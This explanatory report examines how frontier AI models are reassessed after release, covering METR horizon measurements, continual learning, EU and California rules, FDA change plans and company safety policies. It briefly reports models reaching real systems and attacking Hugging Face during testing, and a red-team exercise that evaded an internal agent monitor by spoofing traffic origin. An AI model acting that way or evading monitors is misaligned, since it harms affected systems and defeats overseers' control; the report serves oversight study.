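On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its analysis that had raised the 50% horizons of recent models. METR explains the mistake in a post published later that month. To find a model's horizon, METR fits a curve that gives the probability of success on a task of length *t*:

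*P*(*t*) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*].

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software had included a penalty on large values of *β*, which made every curve too shallow. A shallower curve tends to cross 50% at a longer task for a strong model and at a shorter task for a weak one, so the mistake made growth look somewhat faster than it was.

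The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 20% cut equals about six weeks of progress. If the full 20% applied to Opus 4.5, its horizon would fall from 320 to 256 minutes, which is below the first reading.

Other reasonable choices change the estimate even more. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the figure fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes, a drop equivalent to more than three months of progress. Most of the drop came from a handful of research tasks where Opus 4.6 had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine.

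One of the main researchers behind the measure, writing for METR in January 2026, warned that many people overstate its precision. Even with the new tasks, the interval for Opus 4.5 spans slightly more than two doublings, or about nine months of progress. A model could become 50% more capable after release and still fall within that interval.

The test is also running out of hard tasks, and METR's progress report for February 2026 describes even the expanded set as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. METR also chooses a suitable scaffold for each model, so comparisons between models reflect the scaffolds as well as the weights. Changes to METR's readings can affect other forecasts, since Epoch AI uses the horizon as one of four measures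 in its study of whether progress has accelerated.

A tester can separate real growth from a changed test by keeping a frozen model as a control. Ideally, this would be a model with published weights, run in the same scaffold each time, because no provider can change it. If *x₀* and *x₁* are the product's readings before and after, and *c₀* and *c₁* are the control's, then

real growth = (*x₁*/*x₀*) / (*c₁*/*c₀*).

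If the product's horizon rises by 30% and the control's by 11%, the product itself has improved by about 17%. This comparison works only if the control is about as capable as the product. GPT-4 would have been a poor control for GPT-5 in January, because the new tasks moved their scores in opposite directions.

### The dispute over continual learning

A trend fitted to models with fixed weights cannot show what would happen if models began to learn on the job. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) calls their inability to do this a "huge huge problem". He argues that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice. A language model starts each session with the same abilities, and a user can only rewrite its instructions. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving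 written notes to the next one.

Patel based this partly on his own attempts to use models for editing transcripts and choosing clips. He rated their work five out of ten and still hired people because they learned his preferences. He thought less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does.

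He also expects the solution to bring a "huge discontinuity" in how valuable models are. Copies of one model could work in many different jobs and combine what they learn, so a single system would in effect be learning every job at once. It might become superintelligent without further improvement in its algorithms. A forecaster who extended the old trend would miss this discontinuity.

Anthropic's leaders were more optimistic about the timing. Transformer reports that in August 2025 chief executive Dario Amodei said there was some evidence that continual learning is less difficult than it seems. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that the problem is a major bottleneck.

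In one of two replies that appear with Patel's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives even odds that continual learning will be solved by the end of 2028. He expects AI to surpass people at programming first and then speed up the research that solves the problem. In his scenario, developers begin with a clumsy version, fine-tuning the model every week and later every day on more and more data from real work.

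Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Patel's date of roughly 2032 for dramatic change but not with his view of reinforcement learning. Greenblatt thinks people also learn by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. Current models are worse at judging their own work and need many more examples, but he considers these differences of degree that are already shrinking. He also thinks other problems limit models on many useful tasks. On programming tasks that take a person three hours, for instance, models at the time mostly failed because they were poor agents or got confused.

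Others doubt that forecasts should depend on continual learning. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI wrote that larger systems would end up with something indistinguishable from human learning. According to Transformer, Zvi Mowshowitz expected models to have a transformative effect even without continual learning. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a detailed reply to Patel's essay, Mowshowitz is less sceptical than Patel about the pace of progress.

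In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel explains that AI companies are betting that a model may not need new weights if it can keep six months of work in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. Keeping the same weights would not fully solve the forecaster's problem, because a model with six months of stored experience might be much more capable than it was on release day, and its release score would not show the difference.

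### How fast would a model have to learn?

Whether learning in use changes a forecast depends on how fast it is compared with improvement between releases. Suppose a model gains *r* points a year from use, while the release scores of new models rise by *b* points a year. After *s* years, the older model has gained *rs* points, and the newest model scores *bs* points above the older model's release score. The older model stays ahead only if *r* is greater than *b*.

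If new releases improved by 15 points a year (*b* = 15), a model that learned at 10 points a year (*r* = 10) would fall behind them, and the trend would still describe the best available system. A model that learned at 30 points a year would stay ahead, gaining 45 points in 18 months, where the trend would take three years. Even the slower learning could speed up the trend if developers passed on what the model had learned to its successors. Patel's argument implies that *r* would be large, because many copies would learn at once and share the results. Greenblatt replies that efficient learning might take so much computing power that the gains would come slowly.

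Patel does not expect the change to happen suddenly. He thinks companies will release flawed early versions first and that he will have plenty of warning. If he is right, the first sign might be a growing gap between what models can do at release and what they can do after several months of use, which is the slope error again. Forecasters would see this gap only if someone retested the same products.

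### The predictions in late 2026

| Prediction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Douglas: a satisfying solution in 2026 | Not borne out by any public release, with less than a month left |
| Amodei: less difficult than it seems | Too vague to check, because he gave no date |
| Kokotajlo: even odds by the end of 2028 | Open |
| Patel: even odds by 2032 | Open |

Douglas's prediction looks wrong for released frontier models, whose weights still appeared to be fixed between versions. Anthropic could have an unreleased solution, though, and "satisfying" is open to interpretation. Cursor's Composer already resembles the clumsy early stage in Kokotajlo's scenario and runs on a faster schedule, but it is a specialised coding model, and its published gains from live use are small.

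Patel's doubts about an early solution have held up so far, but one year is little evidence about a forecast for 2032. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he described himself as moderately pessimistic about the short term and "explosively bullish" about the long term.

Benchmark scores kept rising without continual learning. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose from 147.5 in June 2025, the month of Patel's first essay, to 162.5 in June 2026. This 15-point gain almost exactly matched the existing trend. Patel's claim was about whether companies could use models as employees, so the gain does not refute it. His nearer test is whether AI can handle a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts and emailing people for invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week. He gave that even odds by 2028.

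## What do laws and company policies require after release?

European law requires developers of the most capable models to keep assessing them while the models are on the market, and a voluntary code sets out which changes call for a new assessment. California requires a new public report when a developer substantially modifies a model, but largely lets the developer decide what counts as substantial. The leading AI companies promise to reassess their models after significant changes, and Anthropic also reports on all its released models every three to six months. These rules suit occasional, deliberate updates, but a company that retrains another developer's model every few hours could fall outside most of them.

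### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models, whose failure or misuse could affect the whole EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The model's provider, which is the company that puts it on the EU market under its own name, must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

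The Act states these duties only briefly. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, turns them into detailed measures. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web copy of the text, these experts say they expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

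A company that signs the Code must carry out a full risk assessment before release and send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In the report, the company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable. The explanation must include a safety margin that allows for capability the company's testers missed and for improvement after the assessment. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be. The company must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its explanation would no longer hold.

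Measure 1.2 of the Code requires signatories to run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points throughout the model's life. Signatories choose these trigger points but have to justify them to the AI Office. A trigger point can be a date, an amount of training compute, a larger inference budget, wider access for users or a new tool. For example, a developer might rerun its automated cyber tests each time it doubles the number of tokens that customers can use on a task. If the results are worrying, the developer has to test more thoroughly or repeat the full assessment.

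Measure 3.5 requires a company to monitor its model until it withdraws the model from the market, including inside any of its own products built on the model. The Code suggests collecting users' feedback, paying people who find flaws, and watching public forums and software repositories for new ways of using the model. A company that watched repositories could notice a powerful scaffold that its customers had written.

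The same measure gives independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. This would remove one of the main obstacles to outside retesting. The company normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. But the company sets the criteria for choosing the evaluators, and the Code requires only an "adequate number" of them.

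### When a Model Report needs an update

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. The Code gives five examples:

1. One of the conditions that the company listed in its report has come about.
2. The model's capabilities or behaviour have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further post-training, additional tools or more inference compute.
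3. People use the model, or build it into other systems, in a materially different way.
4. The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
5. New findings suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate, or testing methods have materially improved.

The second example covers changes to the weights *w*, the scaffold *s* and the inference budget *b*. It doesn't mention stored experience *m*, but saved notes would also count if they made a system materially more capable. The fifth example applies even if nobody has changed the system, as when OpenAI discovered that its existing tests had missed the persistence of its long-running model.

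The deadline depends on what prompted the update. If the company deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish a full assessment and the updated report before making the change available. It can reuse parts of the earlier assessment that still apply. If the company instead discovers a reason to update, such as an incident or a customer's scaffold, it has "a reasonable amount of time". After confirming an update, it has five business days to give the AI Office access to the updated report. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report first and take up to 15 business days to provide the full one.

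A signatory must also give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. It can skip this update in three cases:

- The model's capabilities, behaviour and access to tools and other resources have not changed since the last report.
- The company will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk the company has identified.

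The six-month rule may have little effect on a company that releases models quickly. If the company releases a much stronger model every five months, the older one may no longer be among its most capable when the first update is due. The duty to respond to material changes still applies to the older model, but no deadline then requires the company to check for them.

The company is the first to judge whether a change "materially" increases a model's capability. OpenAI's dots, for example, gave GPT-6 Astra new tools and longer working times. The Code required a full assessment before launch if that materially increased the model's capability. Otherwise, OpenAI could rely on its earlier results, as it did in public. Outsiders can't check which view OpenAI gave the AI Office, because signatories only have to publish a summary of a Model Report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce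 systemic risks.

Measure 1.1 also requires a signatory to estimate, for each risk it has defined levels for, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of its models has reached. The signatory can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions. It must also make its best effort to collect information for these estimates after release. A company that based its forecast only on release-day scores would ignore the possibility that a model already on the market will reach the next level before a new model does.

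### What the Commission can enforce

The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies. Signing does not conclusively prove compliance.

Companies that have not signed must assess and reduce systemic risks continuously throughout the model's lifecycle, which starts with the first large training run, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission expects them to combine continuing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. If the provider trains the model further, before or after release, the Commission treats the result as the same model, so the duty to assess it continues even under a new version number. The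 guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and impose fines of up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set of requests concerned security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but they reportedly include developers of some of the world's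 most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The requests show that the Commission is interested in monitoring after release. Such requests come before any formal proceedings, so it is not yet clear how strictly the Commission will interpret the duty.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission counts a provider's later training as part of the same model, so a company could argue that the 2027 deadline also covers an old model it has since greatly improved.

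### Approving changes in advance

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions, education or medical devices. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

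Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. For example, a company could sell a hiring tool that regularly adjusts itself to new applications if the documentation covers the adjustment and its effect on performance. Article 15 also requires the provider to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from.

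These duties do not apply yet. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amendment of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices and toys. A system already on the market before the relevant date is generally covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring tool sold before December 2027 might therefore keep learning for years without being covered, if its weights changed without a significant change to its design.

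The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, already approves future changes in advance. Congress gave it explicit authority to do so in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its application to sell a device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, first finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts:

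1. A description of the specific modifications the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests a new version must pass and the way it reaches users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications, including how they affect one another.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a program looks for signs of cancer on lung scans. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain it on images from new types of scanner. It may release new weights *w′* only if, on a separate set of test scans,

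sensitivity(*w′*) ≥ 0.92 and specificity(*w′*) ≥ 0.88,

where sensitivity is the share of cancers that the program finds and specificity is the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. A version that scored 0.95 and 0.85 would find more cancers but also cause more false alarms, so the manufacturer could not release it under the plan. Nor could it use the plan to make the program look for heart disease, because the device has to stay within its intended use.

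The FDA's approach and the EU's high-risk rule both allow frequent retraining without a new approval each time. The FDA reviews the retraining plan, whereas under the AI Act the provider of a hiring or credit system normally checks the plan in its own conformity assessment.

Such a plan would be much harder to write for a general-purpose model. A lung-scan program has one purpose, and its manufacturer can measure most of what matters on a set of scans. A general-purpose model has no such defined use, and the most worrying change may be a capability that nobody thought to include. A developer could still set limits for the dangerous capabilities it knows how to test. The Code comes close to this by requiring companies to state the conditions under which their safety case would fail, but the AI Office does not approve future changes in advance.

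### California's disclosure rule

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report.

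SB 53 leaves each large developer to decide when a model has been "substantially" modified and so needs a new report. The developer must explain how it makes that decision in a published safety framework. It could choose a vague test, or one that is hard to meet, but it must follow its framework even when a release is urgent. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

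The rule applies when a developer releases a modified model, so it does not cover an unmodified model that becomes more capable because customers write better scaffolds or pay for more tokens. The law also requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. But this review updates the company's method without updating its judgment of any particular model.

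### What the companies promise

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July. Each report covers all the company's publicly deployed models, and some internal ones, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Old models therefore stay under review even after Anthropic releases better ones, which the Code's six-month rule does not guarantee. This continued review proved useful in the August 2026 report, where Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment after incidents involving models it had already assessed.

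Anthropic promises a separate analysis between Risk Reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The second is when an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research, and Anthropic allows itself 30 days for that analysis. Neither case clearly covers a released model that gradually becomes more capable through new tools or longer working times. Anthropic would normally address those gains in its next Risk Report, up to six months later.

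Earlier versions of the policy had a trigger designed for this kind of growth. From October 2024, Anthropic required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines training compute with improvements in training methods, or after six months of accumulated post-training enhancements. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy updates page that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late and extended the interval from three months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation. It also admits that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting. A complete rewrite of the policy in February 2026 replaced this trigger with Risk Reports.

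The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards do not address. It sets no fixed interval for reassessment. One example of a covered deployment is a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as permission to fine-tune it or an important new feature, if OpenAI's earlier reports no longer reasonably apply as a result. Another is an incremental update with an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability. OpenAI can recognise such an update only if it also tests smaller updates or notices the increase in some other way.

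The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a risk assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. The company assesses later versions again if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better, a test that closely resembles the one in the EU Code. This duty ends when the company retires the model. It also ends when the company releases a more capable one, even if many customers still use the old model and continue to improve the software around it.

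All three companies once had numerical triggers. In December 2023, OpenAI promised evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The newer policies rely more on the company's judgment of what is significant. This lets them cover a new tool that requires no training compute, but it makes a broken promise harder to prove. Outsiders could have shown that Anthropic was three days late if they had known the dates of its evaluations, but they have much less chance of showing that it wrongly judged a change insignificant.

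The rules also differ in what happens when a reassessment finds unacceptable risks. A signatory of the Code may continue to offer a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model, and then assess the risks again. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place. Its current policy requires a delay only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, though it may still choose to pause at other times. Companies can also rewrite these policies because they are voluntary, and Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

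| Rule | What triggers a new assessment or report | Timing relative to the change | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A material change in capability, tools, inference compute or use; a serious incident; six months for the most capable models | Before a deliberate change goes live; otherwise within a reasonable time | A summary, where necessary to assess or reduce risks |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | A substantial modification that the provider did not plan for | Before the modified system goes on the market | No general duty to publish the assessment |
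| FDA change control plans | A significant change outside the authorised plan | Before release; planned changes need only pass the plan's tests | The guidance recommends a public summary of the plan |
| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Before or at release | A report on the developer's website |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Three to six months; a significantly more capable model | On a schedule; at public release for a much stronger model; within 30 days for a riskier internal one | A report with redactions |
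| OpenAI (April 2025) | A change that makes earlier reports inapplicable; an unexpected jump in capability | Before deployment | Results for major releases, with redactions |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | When a later version meets the test; no fixed interval | No general promise to publish |

### A product retrained every five hours

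These rules are hard to apply to Cursor's Composer because it is built on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 and has a five-hour training cycle. In the EU, the first legal issue is whether Cursor counts as the provider of a general-purpose model or only as a customer that has adapted one.

The European Commission calls a company that changes another provider's model a downstream modifier. It considers the modifier to be the provider of a new model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of this, it uses training compute. If *B* is the compute used to train the original model and *M* is the compute used for the modification, the modifier becomes a provider when

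*M* > *B*/3.

This is the same as the modifier's own training making up more than a quarter of the total, because *M*/(*B* + *M*) is one quarter when *M* = *B*/3.

If the modifier cannot be expected to know *B* and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations when the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ when it does not. The choice of threshold can make a very large difference to a product that retrains continually.

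Suppose the original model uses 30 billion parameters per token and was trained on 30 trillion tokens (both figures are made up). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so *B* is about 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 5.4 × 10²⁴. If the modifier trains on 5 billion tokens in each five-hour cycle, a cycle takes about 9 × 10²⁰ operations. The table is based on the assumption that all the cycles together count as one modification.

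| What the modifier knows | Threshold (operations) | Cycles needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original model's compute | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | About 2,000 | 14 months |
| Only that the original has systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 3,700 | 25 months |
| Only that the original does not have systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | About 37 | 8 days |

The assumption that the cycles add up matters because the Commission's criterion refers to the compute used for "the modification", in the singular. If each update counted separately, at about one six-thousandth of the original compute, the company could retrain forever without becoming a provider. A regulator would have good reason to reject that reading, because it would defeat the purpose of the threshold. Cursor also trained Composer extensively before releasing it, and that training alone might exceed a third of Kimi's compute. Whether Cursor counts as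 a provider therefore depends mainly on how much compute it used in total.

Compute is also a poor measure of what a modification achieves. The survey by Davidson and colleagues showed that fine-tuning with little compute can bring large gains on some tasks, so a modifier could greatly improve a model while using a small fraction of the one-third limit. The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy and promises to judge case by case, so it could still treat a smaller modification as significant. But in its General FAQ, the Commission reassures companies that most fine-tuning will not make them providers.

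If Cursor is below the threshold, it has none of the Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models. Moonshot remains responsible for the model it released but cannot control what Cursor does with the weights. If Cursor is above the threshold, its duties depend on the original model. When the original does not have systemic risk, the modifier mainly has to document its changes, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its own training data. None of these duties requires testing for dangerous capabilities. When the original does have systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model has it too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the full duties to assess and reduce risks.

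If a modifier had those full duties and had also signed the Code, it would have to fully assess any new checkpoint that materially weakened the case for the model's safety before releasing it to users, because every new checkpoint is a deliberate change. A full assessment would take longer than five hours, so the company would have to argue that no single update is material.

That argument could be right about each update but wrong about all of them together. If each update made the model 0.1% more capable by some suitable measure, nobody would call any one of them material. But a five-hour cycle allows 876 updates in six months, which together would make the model about 2.4 times as capable (1.001⁸⁷⁶ ≈ 2.4).

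The Code partly addresses this problem in its rule on "similarly safe or safer" models. To use this exemption, a company has to compare its model with a reference model that was on the market before the Code's publication or has been through a full assessment, so it cannot simply compare each checkpoint with the one before. The new checkpoint's scores on lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The company must also have no other reason to expect a materially greater risk.

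A workable procedure based on this would be to fully assess one checkpoint, run automated tests of dangerous capabilities on every later one, and stop deploying new weights when the total change since the full assessment exceeded a preset limit. This would resemble an FDA change control plan without the regulator's approval. Cursor would have to add tests for gains in dangerous capabilities to its existing checks. It would also still need slower, more thorough assessments, because automated tests can miss rare behaviour and abilities that appear only in long tasks. Reports would still lag behind deployment, because Cursor has five business days to send the AI Office an updated report and could deploy about 33 newer checkpoints in that time.

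SB 53 would probably not apply to such a product. With the made-up figures, training the original model took about a twentieth of the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the five-hour cycles would take more than 50 years to add the rest. A code editor is not normally a high-risk system under the AI Act, although a customer could use the model to build a high-risk system.

If Moonshot ran the same five-hour cycle on its own model, the European Commission would count all of that training as part of the original model's lifecycle, and the one-third threshold would not apply. If the model had systemic risk, Moonshot would have to assess it continuously from the first update, while an independent company doing the same training on the same weights might have no such duty for more than a year.

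## How often should a released model be reassessed?

Too little data exists to name one best interval for every model. A fixed schedule guarantees reassessment, but a dangerous change can go unnoticed for months between assessments. Reassessing after changes or incidents can catch problems sooner, but only if someone notices and reports them. A sensible scheme would combine all three triggers, with quick automated tests after every change and full assessments much less often. Some of the methods this scheme needs have no published test on a released frontier model.

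### Fixed dates

Suppose a developer reviews a product every *P* months, and a dangerous change is equally likely to arrive at any moment. If it arrives *x* months after the last review, it stays unseen for the remaining *P* − *x* months. The average is

(1/*P*) ∫₀ᴾ (*P* − *x*) d*x* = *P*/2.

The EU code and Anthropic's policy both allow up to six months between reviews. At that interval, a dangerous change goes undetected for three months on average and almost six at worst. A product updated every five hours could go through about 876 checkpoints in six months, so the developer would serve, on average, about 438 checkpoints with the change before the next review.

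The calculation assumes that the review finds the problem. If each review detects it with probability *d*, independently of the others, the average rises to

*P*(1/*d* − 1/2).

At a detection rate of 50%, reviews every six months would take nine months on average to detect the change. Improving the tests can therefore shorten the delay more than running them more often. Raising *d* from 50% to 100% cuts the delay from nine months to three, while halving *P* cuts it only to four and a half.

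A known date also gives a company time to prepare. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, warn that the company could select favourable documents or influence how staff behave during the review. They discuss outside assessors who work inside AI companies, mostly to examine the companies' own use of AI, but the warning applies to any scheduled inspection. Random visits, which nuclear and food inspectors already make, would reduce the problem, but they are harder to arrange at an AI company, which may need time to vet the visitors and set up secure access.

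### Changes and new evidence

A developer can also reassess a system whenever it changes. Charnock and colleagues suggest triggers much like those in the EU code, plus others such as wider permissions for agents. This approach uses scarce testers when the risk is most likely to have changed. But outsiders can't see most of these changes, so they depend on the developer to report them, and they may disagree with the developer about whether a change is large enough to call for reassessment.

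Vague triggers make such disagreements more likely. Google DeepMind says it may test more often if progress makes its "safety buffer" inadequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the company 10% on evaluation frequency because the company doesn't explain the buffer or what determines how often it runs the tests. A trigger based on the developer's own changes also misses capability gains that come from a customer writing a better scaffold.

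New evidence can justify a reassessment even when the system has not changed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Murray, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on an expert workshop about risk models, which describe how an AI system could lead to harm and how likely each step is. The experts did not agree on how often to update these models. They generally agreed that changes in the evidence should prompt updates, because a fixed schedule alone can be too slow during rapid change and waste effort in quiet periods. Their examples include a new kind of attack, a new test result and the failure of a core assumption.

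The workshop also favoured a register that lists each assumption with its evidence and the experts' confidence in it. For CodeBot, the hypothetical coding assistant, one entry might read "customers rarely spend more than 1 million tokens on a task". If a price cut made 20 million tokens affordable, the developer could use the register to see which conclusions to check.

Evidence often comes too late, though. An incident may have already harmed someone, and a company can overlook it. In April 2026, one of Anthropic's models reached real computer systems, and the company overlooked the incident for about three months.

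### Assessors who stay

Charnock and colleagues conclude that outside assessors should have continuous access to frontier developers and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and the largest American banks have examiners on site all year. Assessors based at an AI developer could investigate a change without negotiating a new contract, and could check whether an earlier fix still worked. They might also grow too close to the company, so colleagues who work elsewhere should review their findings.

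AI companies have tried only short versions of this. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. Changing one setting made an agent's traffic look as if it came from another source, and the monitor ignored it. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, but could not query the model involved.

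OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside the company for four months, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. The initial work covers alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so it will not show whether products already on the market have become more capable.

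### METR's case for starting before release

A schedule also needs a starting point. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues against organising tests around public release. Crash tests work for cars because a car mainly endangers people once someone drives it, but a powerful model can harm the public while its developer still keeps it private. Thieves can steal the weights, employees can misuse the model in secret, and the model can pursue unintended goals, even during training. A test just before release comes too late to prevent any of this.

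METR wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities at least before widespread internal use, forecast what planned models will be able to do, and protect the weights before building stronger models. It still thinks pre-deployment tests are probably necessary, because they can prevent harm from outside users.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal safety testing, which supports the argument. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, as saying afterwards that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm".

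The schedule should therefore start with the first wide internal use. It should also continue after a model's retirement if the developer keeps the weights. METR notes that taking a model off an API stops misuse through the API but not theft of the weights. A thief could run an old model in a scaffold that did not exist when anyone last tested the model.

### The Oxford proposals for models that keep learning

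Periodic tests work least well for a model whose weights change continuously. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes several ways to monitor such a model between full assessments, but says none is fully developed.

One approach is to reassess a model when it has drifted too far from the version that testers assessed. Drift has to be measured from that version because the total change can't be reliably inferred from the size of each update. If 876 updates each moved the weights by a distance *s*, the total distance would be 876*s* if they all pointed the same way, but only about √876 × *s* ≈ 30*s* if their directions were random.

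It is unclear what the developer should measure, since neither the distance between weights nor differences in outputs reliably show what a model has learned. A limit on scores in dangerous-capability tests addresses the concern more directly, but it protects only against capabilities that someone thought to test.

The Initiative would also require logs of what a model learned from its users. If CodeBot began helping attackers, investigators could search them for the conversations that taught it to. Logs help explain a problem after someone has found it, and they would contain private conversations that the developer could not freely share.

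A more ambitious proposal is to build models with a stable part, which holds safety behaviour such as refusals, and a separate part that learns. Current models have no such division. Under continuous certification, regulators would monitor the model's behaviour in real time instead of approving the model once, and would need permanent access to the developer's systems.

The last proposal relies on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Researchers might find, for example, 50 internal features that together produce refusals. After each batch of updates, software would check whether those features still worked. This could take less work than trying thousands of prompts, and might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed. But today's methods map a fixed model, and researchers have no mature way to track its features as it learns. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's four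 assessors, plans to use interpretability to monitor training runs, which may be an early trial of this approach.

### Grounded continuous evaluation

*Beyond Static Snapshots* (Henry, April 2026) proposes a framework called grounded continuous evaluation. Its three principles are that testers should draw their questions from real interactions, run light tests throughout training and not only at the end, and judge whole sequences of actions in a simulated environment instead of single answers.

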